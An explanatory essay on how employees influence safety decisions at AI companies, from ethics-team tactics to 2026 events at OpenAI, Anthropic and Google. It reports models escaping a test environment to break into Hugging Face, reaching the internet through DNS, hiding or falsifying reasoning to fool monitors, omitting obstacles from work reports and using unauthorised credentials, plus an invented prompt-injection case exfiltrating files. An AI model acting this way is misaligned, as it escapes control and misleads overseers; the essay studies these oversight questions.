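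Even receptive product managers have launch dates to meet, and companies judge their teams by launches and by measures such as revenue or the number of users. Companies often bring in ethics staff after the model is trained, when a serious repair would delay the launch. The benefit of launching on time appears in this quarter's figures, whereas the harm is only a possibility, and if the repair works, nobody sees the harm it prevented. One intern's job was to find evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw any that was strong enough.

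For the same reason, ethics staff found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed. Measuring a problem requires little from a product team, but fixing it competes with the team's own plans. Two of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that some faults in generative AI products were known inside their companies before release and made the news afterwards.

Reorganisations can then destroy the influence an advocate has built up. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. An advocate with formal authority keeps it when a friendly manager moves, but one who relied on that friendship has to start again. The team may also disappear. Several people in the 2023 interviews lost their jobs before or after taking part, and one said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight".

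Without a rule for when to stop a launch, the person who asks for a delay gets blamed for it. One man who had started his company's work on AI ethics left because he expected to be the first to see a serious problem close to a launch, and would then have had to blow the whistle without protection. Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalised groups felt this pressure most. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

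### Tactics and their costs

Advocates often describe a danger as a fault in the product. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make something better. This works because few people object to a better product, but it leaves the advocate with little to say about harms that customers won't notice. It also works better for problems that affect many users. One engineer who wanted to promote local civic content on a social media platform met resistance because that content was too small a part of the platform to improve the product team's main metrics. At a frontier company, the same approach would probably work well for an agent that deletes customers' files. It would help much less with a model that behaves well for customers but might help one of them make a weapon.

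A vivid example can be more persuasive than a general warning. One of Rakova's participants sent influential colleagues screenshots of an algorithm's worst results, much as Stan Spray showed visitors his burned circuit boards. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had shown the value of such work by investigating possible bias in models being prepared for release. The volunteers were not paid for this work and sometimes risked their careers.

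A more lasting method is to make the concern part of a compulsory review. Ahlawat and colleagues describe staff who began with an optional process and spent their time "banging on virtual doors" to get people to use it. Product teams gradually got used to it, and with support from the company's leaders it became compulsory. One company added it to the existing reviews for privacy, security and accessibility, so teams expected it and had to think about possible harms beforehand. Some participants said that senior leaders read the documents closely and asked about data that looked selectively chosen.

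However, a checklist covers only the risks its author thought of, and a new model may be dangerous in a new way. Engineers also want a number to aim for. When one advocate recommended a tool for measuring fairness, they asked him whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and he had no good answer. Once a team reaches the pass mark, it has little reason to do better. Ali's interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists for such reasons, but valued them as a way to bring in experts who could discuss a product in depth.

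Advocates gain influence more quickly by finding a senior sponsor. Executives who cared about ethics gave teams money and staff, and sometimes took their side against product leaders. One interviewee's early advice had been to persuade the chief executive to make an ethical measure one of the company's main goals. But the advocate then has to keep the sponsor's goodwill, perhaps by staying quiet about lesser problems, and may lose all influence when the sponsor leaves.

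Advocates also use the threat of outside pressure. Some of Rakova's participants asked in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to an investigative news organisation. The law is a stronger threat. An interviewee in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, no amount of disagreement from executives mattered. But relying on these threats lets lawyers and journalists decide which dangers get attention. One team moved so much of its effort to compliance that its work on explaining AI decisions to users suffered. A product manager who worked on fairness said it was virtually impossible to get approval for a measure that made the product notably worse unless there was a legal risk in the near future.

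A public crisis briefly gives ethics staff much more power. One engineer used such a moment to turn an emergency measure for identifying sensitive content into a broader project. Advocates can have a proposal ready for the next crisis, but that means waiting for harm to occur, and with the most dangerous AI systems it might be too late to act after the first crisis.

### One finding, with and without a veto

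Suppose a company is about to launch an AI agent that answers customers' email. Ten days before the launch, a safety tester hides instructions in an incoming message, and in 6 of 200 trials the agent sends private files to a stranger. A full repair would take three weeks. (The case is invented.)

If the tester can only make recommendations, she takes the result to the product manager, who asks how often this would happen to real customers. She can't say, because the agent has no customers yet. His engineers add a filter that blocks the wording she used. The agent now fails once in 200 trials, but she thinks an attacker would reword the message. The launch committee records the problem as "mitigated" and schedules the full repair for next quarter. She would normally appeal to a vice-president who has supported her before, but he moved to another division last month. The agent launches on time.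 In the next quarter the company reorganises the engineering team, and nobody takes over the repair. No one has lied or broken a rule, and the company can say that its safety team reviewed the agent.

Now suppose the tester has a veto. The company may not launch an agent that can send private files unless she certifies that it resisted hidden instructions in 3,000 trials without a failure. Passing all 3,000 gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. The product manager has the same deadline and the same filter, but the agent soon fails a trial and she refuses to certify it, so he has to find something she will accept. One of his engineers suggests switching off attachments, which takes two days. Without them the agent can't send files, so it launches on time, and attachments return after the full repair.

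Her evidence was the same in both cases, but without the veto she had to convince the product manager that the problem was worth a delay. The veto required him to solve the problem before launch, which needlessly kept a useful feature from customers if her test was unrealistic.

### Who should hold a veto

At the workshop where Rakova and colleagues heard the proposal for vetoes at every level, thirteen groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups argued that a company should ask whether to build a system at all before asking how to make it fair, and that work must stop if the answer was no. They wanted internal committees, board members and outside investors to have the power to stop work. For individual employees, they proposed whistleblower protection, which lets someone report a danger but doesn't by itself stop a launch. Most importantly, nobody should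 be able to use other considerations to overrule a decision to stop.

This was a self-selected group interested in responsible AI, and they did not test the idea at a real company. Taken literally, it could stop a lot of harmless work. If 20 people each had a veto and each independently objected by mistake to 2% of harmless launches, together they would block about a third of those launches.

Some ethics staff don't want this power. Many of those interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* thought their job was to provide information, and that they did not know enough to weigh a product's risks against its benefits. One was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to save time, but still thought those teams should make the final decision. A narrow veto partly answers the objection that ethics staff don't know enough, because the tester in the example only had to judge whether the agent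 had passed, not whether it was good for the world.

But a narrow veto is easier to get round. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on companies' own safety teams to limit the scope of their work or give approval early to meet a launch date. Suppose the product manager had persuaded the tester to save time by running 200 trials instead of 3,000. The tester would still have her veto, but an agent that fails once in 200 trials on average, five times the limit, would pass the shorter test 37% of the time. It would almost never pass the longer one.

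Managers can also avoid the reviewer. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that some product teams settled ethical questions without consulting the ethics team, and that some kept release dates secret. One participant could not get proper access to the version of a product that customers would use, and had to write programs to collect its output. In the example, the manager could describe the agent as a minor update that needs no certificate, or ask an executive to change the rule.

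*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends independent auditors, whose judgement depends less on the company's commercial interests. An internal reviewer also needs some independence. Richard Shay had it because he worked for a different agency from the people he was criticising. A tester at an AI company would have similar independence if she chose the tests and reported to the board, and if the product's managers had no say in her pay.

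An unused veto would still be hard to interpret, because product teams might be fixing every problem in advance or the reviewer might be afraid to object. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies count how often a product update fails an ethical measure and goes ahead anyway. A company with a veto could also record each time someone shortened a test or exempted a product from it.

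## Whether insiders have changed safety decisions at AI companies

An employee may ask for a safeguard in March and see her company adopt it in June without having had any influence, because an accident, a regulator or a rival may have persuaded the executives in between. Four tests help to tell the difference. An insider has a good claim to have changed a decision if:

1. someone inside the company proposed the change before the company decided on it;
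2. the people who made the decision cite the proposal or the person behind it;
3. rival explanations, such as an accident, a new law or a competitor's move, are weaker;
4. the change lasted.

The tests can miss real influence, because executives seldom name the researcher whose memo changed their minds. They can also exaggerate it, since a company that wants to look responsible may give its staff too much credit. A temporary pause can still succeed if the safeguards staff build during it stay in place.

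### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to find a way, within four years, to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the team. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In one experiment the team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superhuman AI. The resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its supervisor but below GPT-4's full ability.

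Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Citing about half a dozen unnamed people, *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it anything close to 20%. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it.

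The promise was also vague. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and 400 a year later. A team with 20 units would then have everything OpenAI had promised, but only 5% of the company's capacity. If OpenAI meant to build up to 20 units over four years, it could give the team very little in the first year and still claim to be on schedule.

Sutskever and Leike probably deserve credit for the team's existence, since they were senior advocates of this research and OpenAI put them in charge of it. The announcement also helped OpenAI recruit researchers and look responsible while governments were considering regulation. But the team lasted only ten months. Its leaders had won a public promise of computing power, but there was no agreed way to measure whether OpenAI was keeping it, and they still had to ask for chips that the company also wanted for its products.

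### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had prepared a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors, so an insider had made a case for the dismissal before the board acted.

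It is less clear how far the dispute concerned safety. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the board's decision resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors who depend on the chief executive for information cannot oversee safety if they don't trust what he tells them.

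Within days about 95% of the company's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director who had voted against him left the board.

By the four tests, this letter is the clearest case of employees changing a major decision at an AI company. They made their demand before the board, the only body with formal power over the chief executive, gave way. They got most of what they wanted in the settlement, and Altman was still chief executive three years later. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for his return, but the prospect of losing nearly all the staff made their pressure hard to resist.

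The employees had reasons for opposing the dismissal other than hostility to oversight. The board had told them little about why it had acted, and many expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A board's right to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff will leave with him, so directors who want to use it on safety grounds also need to persuade employees.

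### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic tried to settle such questions in advance with its safety framework. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stronger protection against theft and misuse at each level. Under this policy, if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic's staff wrote the policy, but they credited ARC Evals, the outside group that became METR, with key ideas.

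The policy visibly affected a product in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give someone with basic technical training real help towards a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with its third level of safeguards. These included filters against such requests and tighter protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. However, Anthropic could also rewrite the policy that was meant to restrain it, and eight days before the launch it narrowed the security requirement to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

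Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company would not help anyone by stopping model training. Anthropic never announced a pause under the old pledge, so nobody knows whether it would have followed it.

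The insiders who wrote the policy therefore deserve a good deal of credit for the tests and safeguards, which remained after the policy was rewritten. They deserve little for the promise to pause, which the company abandoned under competitive pressure they had known about from the start.

Dario Amodei has described another way employees' preferences can spread a safety practice. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that applicants may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much candidates care about it.

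### The break-in at Hugging Face

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other unnamed services. METR investigated and found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the models had also shared what amounted to a message board for months during training, and OpenAI noticed this only after the break-in.

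OpenAI first responded by halting research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two causes for the slowdown: the break-in, and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It mentions no campaign by employees. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also described the measures as part of a general tightening of standards as models improved, and insisted that they were more than a reaction to the break-in.

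The break-in is the simplest explanation for the emergency stop. OpenAI's staff had more to do with the other cause, the test result. They ran the tests on Astra, and OpenAI cited the Critical threshold that their colleagues had written into the Preparedness Framework well before the decision. Those colleagues have a reasonable claim to part of the credit for the slowdown, though nobody can say whether the company would have stopped its largest run for the test result alone.

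The incident also led OpenAI to accept an expensive safeguard. Before July, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of its more capable models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any readable reasoning.

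OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors, and says it will not charge customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The Superalignment team reportedly never received the 20% of computing it had been promised, though the two percentages are shares of different things. Three years later, an accident helped secure large, continuing spending on safety.

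Safety staff also gained a narrow power to stop work. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

On 20 September a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitor caught it, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company resumed both on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

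In November the company introduced Control Room, a central switch for research jobs. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. When a monitor or a person orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. Raj (2026) adds in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough to proceed.

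The incidents caused the two pauses, both of which ended. OpenAI's safety and security staff deserve credit for much of what the company built during and after the pauses. Some of these staff may have asked for wider monitoring before July without getting it, in which case OpenAI widened its monitoring because of the break-in rather than their requests. OpenAI described no such request in its August statement.

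### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees were also campaigning openly for a slower pace. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", already widely discussed in August 2026, asked the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. More than 1,100 people had signed it at launch. Former OpenAI employees counted 394 signatories from OpenAI, about a third of the total.

The companies endorsed the letter, which required little of them at first because a company can agree to prepare for a slowdown without slowing down. In the week OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported.

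On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and called for the industry and governments to coordinate their pace. Altman made the same promise about evaluators. The letter preceded these commitments, and Amodei's title repeats a phrase from it, which suggests that the campaign influenced at least how he described the problem. But he and the letter's organisers could have taken the phrase from the same earlier discussions.

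There are strong competing explanations for Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links it to alarm over the details of the Hugging Face attack. In his commentary on the evaluators, Mowshowitz describes the promise as a response to Anthropic's pledge. Altman could have had both motives without having read the letter. OpenAI also hasn't fully kept the promise, because it put limits on the evaluators in November.

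Attributing the August pause to the letter is even harder. In its statement, OpenAI gives other causes for the two-week pause and doesn't give its start and end dates.

The petition's most plausible effect was on what executives believed about their staff. A chief executive who slows down risks losing ambitious researchers to a faster rival, and Altman had seen in 2023 how much power employees had when they threatened to leave together. He could see from several hundred signatures that many employees would accept a slower pace, and perhaps preferred it. This would have made a slowdown less risky for him without giving him a new reason to want one. Petitions are well suited to producing this effect, though it is impossible to measure.

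Senior insiders made more specific proposals in November. On the 22nd, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them. Altman publicly called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. About a week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI companies agree on shared capability limits and prove that they have adequate safeguards before exceeding one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want the criteria for the first limit to focus on how easily models can be monitored, because OpenAI has found that this becomes harder as models become more capable.

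Pachocki made his proposal first and the chief executive cited it, which is stronger evidence of influence than the letter's signatories have. But Altman and Brockman published theirs within hours of Amodei's proposals for legislation, so they may also have wanted to keep up with a rival. They did not say who would enforce the limits, and no company had yet stopped on reaching one. They argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, and gave OpenAI's pause as an example of a sacrifice it had made without knowing whether other companies were being as careful.

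### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

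These qualities are closely connected. Suppose a customer asks an agent to update a spreadsheet, but the agent lacks permission to open the file. A less persistent agent reports the problem and stops, while a more persistent one may helpfully find the customer another copy or may use a colleague's password without authorisation. Training that rewards finished tasks can encourage both behaviours.

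This is the strongest evidence from 2026 that insiders have changed a safety decision. The researchers raised their concerns before the decision, the reported reason for the delay matches what they found, and the company gave up a planned release. Other pressures could also explain the delay. OpenAI had paused training a week earlier after its agents entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A release then would have attracted criticism whatever the researchers said. But these pressures explain OpenAI's general caution better than they explain why this particular model failed.

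The effect of the test results is hard to separate from that of the advocacy, because somebody still has to argue that a fault is serious enough to justify delaying a model. Jain and the executives may have agreed as soon as they saw the results, in which case the researchers' contribution was good testing. The executives may instead have wanted to release the model until the researchers talked them out of it, which would be a much rarer achievement. Jain's statement doesn't show which happened, and as a senior manager she had far more influence than an ordinary researcher.

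OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the earlier model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. One would expect the successor to be clearly better on both.

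The evidence is mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model, which compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading people who monitored its written reasoning. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

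GPT-6.2 may still be better than the shelved model, since the comparison is with an older one. But the known improvement is mostly in the safeguards around the model, and its reporting, one of the original complaints, appears to be worse than that of the version customers already had. The researchers' concerns stopped one release but did not set a standard that the next model clearly met.

### Anthropic's delay

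In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, too, had later slowed down, delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company had planned to begin work on its next model in November but would now begin in January, to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

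If Amodei's account is right, it rules out the most obvious alternative to advocacy as an explanation for the delay. But he does not say who proposed the delay. Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was quoting Amodei's first essay, so the chief executive may have influenced the researcher rather than the other way round. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing the theft of its weights. In its prospectus on 26 October, it had told investors about a delay of more than a month and given protection against theft as the reason.

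The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to begin. The author still believes that Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the company kept releasing commercial products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of two other models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

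Amodei announced a second restriction in the same essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Tech Trenches complains that the company will decide for itself which research counts as safety. The 14-day restriction is an experiment, and the delayed training run had not begun when he published the essay, so it is too early to know whether either change will last.

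Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, then delayed a training run nine months later although the pledge no longer bound it. This weakens the case that written promises are the main achievement of internal advocacy. The leaders' sincerity may have mattered more than the text, but employees who rely on that sincerity will have little to appeal to if the leaders change their minds.

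### Staff divided over unreleased models

By November some employees wanted their companies to go much further. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Researchers told her that these models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

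The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also pointed to the delay in pretraining.

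OpenAI had set out its requirements in a statement on 18 November, six days before the Axios report, so they can't be a response to it. The company now demands safety cases throughout training and accepts, as IT之家 reports, that this will slow releases. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) that OpenAI cited its training pauses and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of its caution. The requirements may be a response to the internal arguments that Axios describes, but OpenAI attributed them to the growing power of its models and to what it had learned from the incidents.

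The statement also supports Anthropic's objection to keeping models inside the company. In research, OpenAI's models run in closed environments without live access to the internet. Once employees use a model for their own work, they may give it access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. A model that exceeds its authorisation could do great damage there even if no customer used it. Employees who only prevented a public release would have stopped misuse by customers but left much of the danger from the model itself.

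Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not say how many people at either company hold each view. Alarmed people are probably more willing to speak to a reporter than satisfied ones. Still, with two dozen sources, the dispute is unlikely to be the invention of a few people, and neither company denied in its reply that it existed.

No decision had followed by the end of November. Exame notes that neither company announced a general halt to releases, and that OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT the day before the article appeared. That model is separate from the unreleased ones in dispute. If either company later keeps one of those for internal use or stops training its successor, the article will show that employees had argued for it first, but not whether their arguments persuaded anyone or whether the executives were waiting for another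 incident.

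## Google employees and military contracts, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after thousands of its employees objected. In April 2026 it signed a much broader one on the same day that hundreds of employees asked it not to. By then Google had withdrawn its promise not to build AI for weapons, and the Pentagon had punished a rival, Anthropic, for insisting on limits.

### Project Maven

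Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. Google's software was meant to speed up this work by "automatically classifying images of objects and people", according to a Gizmodo report quoted in The Week's *Project Maven*. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes this analysis as part of how the military chooses targets.

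Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, drew her colleagues' attention to the project in an internal blog post. Many engineers feared the military would use the software to pick out people to kill, according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, thought the company would cross a significant line if it could do such work without internal dissent.

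More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract. Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration* (2018) quotes their view that Google "should not be in the business of war". Thubron's *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down* reports more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. Fortune (2018) described outside pressure from a wider petition by tech workers, aimed at Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and from an open letter by researchers.

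In early June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its AI Principles. In them it promised not to make AI for weapons intended mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles still allowed other military work. That October Google stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

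This campaign does well on the four tests in the previous section. The employees made their demand before Google decided, Google did much of what they asked, including leaving Maven, and its promise on weapons lasted more than six years. But the campaign had much less effect on drone warfare, and did not achieve what some employees wanted, which was to keep AI out of drone strikes. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, took over the leading role.

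### The end of the weapons pledge

Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that the sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

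DeepMind gradually became more closely tied to the rest of Google, which sold to armed forces. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with militaries. They were worried about Project Nimbus, under which Google sells cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. They also wanted a new body to oversee such work. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that Google had taken no decisive action in response.

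On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The announcement also argued that democracies should lead in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner cannot reconcile this with the announcement. Employees lost a useful argument when the wording changed. Before, an engineer who objected to a contract only had to show that it was for a weapon. Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, so she has to estimate both, perhaps for uses she knows nothing about.

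In January 2026 Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind vice-president, told staff at a town-hall meeting that the company was "leaning more" into national security work. By then the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform that makes Google's Gemini chatbot available to all defence personnel. But in February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

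### Anthropic's refusal

Critics of "any lawful use" clauses object that the law allows some of the uses that worry them most. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can legally buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. The Pentagon's directive also does not ban autonomous weapons.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account Anthropic gave a court of its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September it demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

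In the last week of February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told Anthropic that if it did not give way by Friday, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, and on 4 March Hegseth issued notices designating the company under two separate laws.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the deadline. It claimed to have protected the same red lines, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees protested and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, and OpenAI later said it had agreed changes, including an explicit ban on using its systems to spy on Americans.

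Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California struck one down, ruling that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that its motives were irrelevant. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block work the department considered necessary. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

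On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with no decision yet, Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could exclude a company over a safeguard that employees persuaded it to build into a model.

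### Turner's search for one ally

Alex Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In January 2026, after officers of the Department of Homeland Security shot two people dead, he began trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to the department. He soon broadened his campaign to include the Pentagon, which wanted Gemini on its classified networks. The details of the campaign come almost entirely from him.

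Turner decided against a mass petition as his main tactic. Google had already ignored a large one about immigration enforcement, and he guessed that its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and strikes. He thought the company could do without 100 ordinary research engineers but would fear losing a few people it could not replace. He first imagined recruiting ten such people, then settled on Dean, Google's 30th employee and one of the leaders of the Gemini project. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge and often criticised the government in public.

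Turner also thought that Google could break up a group more easily than it could sway one determined person. Suppose five senior researchers agree to resign together if Google signs, and the company offers each of them $15 million to stay. Once two accept, the other three will expect the threat to fail and may drop it too. Dean's resignation alone could do enough damage, but Turner had no comparable substitute if Dean declined.

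In February Dean answered a message from Turner and suggested writing to Hassabis, Sundar Pichai and the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied to Turner, but Dean agreed to meet him for lunch in March. Before they could meet, Hegseth issued his ultimatum to Anthropic.

Turner was then in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked Stuart Russell, the association's best-known figure, to support Anthropic publicly. Russell, a computer scientist, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. He agreed on stage to seek a statement from the association, which promised to poll its members. The association neither polled them nor issued a statement. Its interim director told Turner that it could not act before the Friday deadline, and later said one reason was that Anthropic had already made its position clear.

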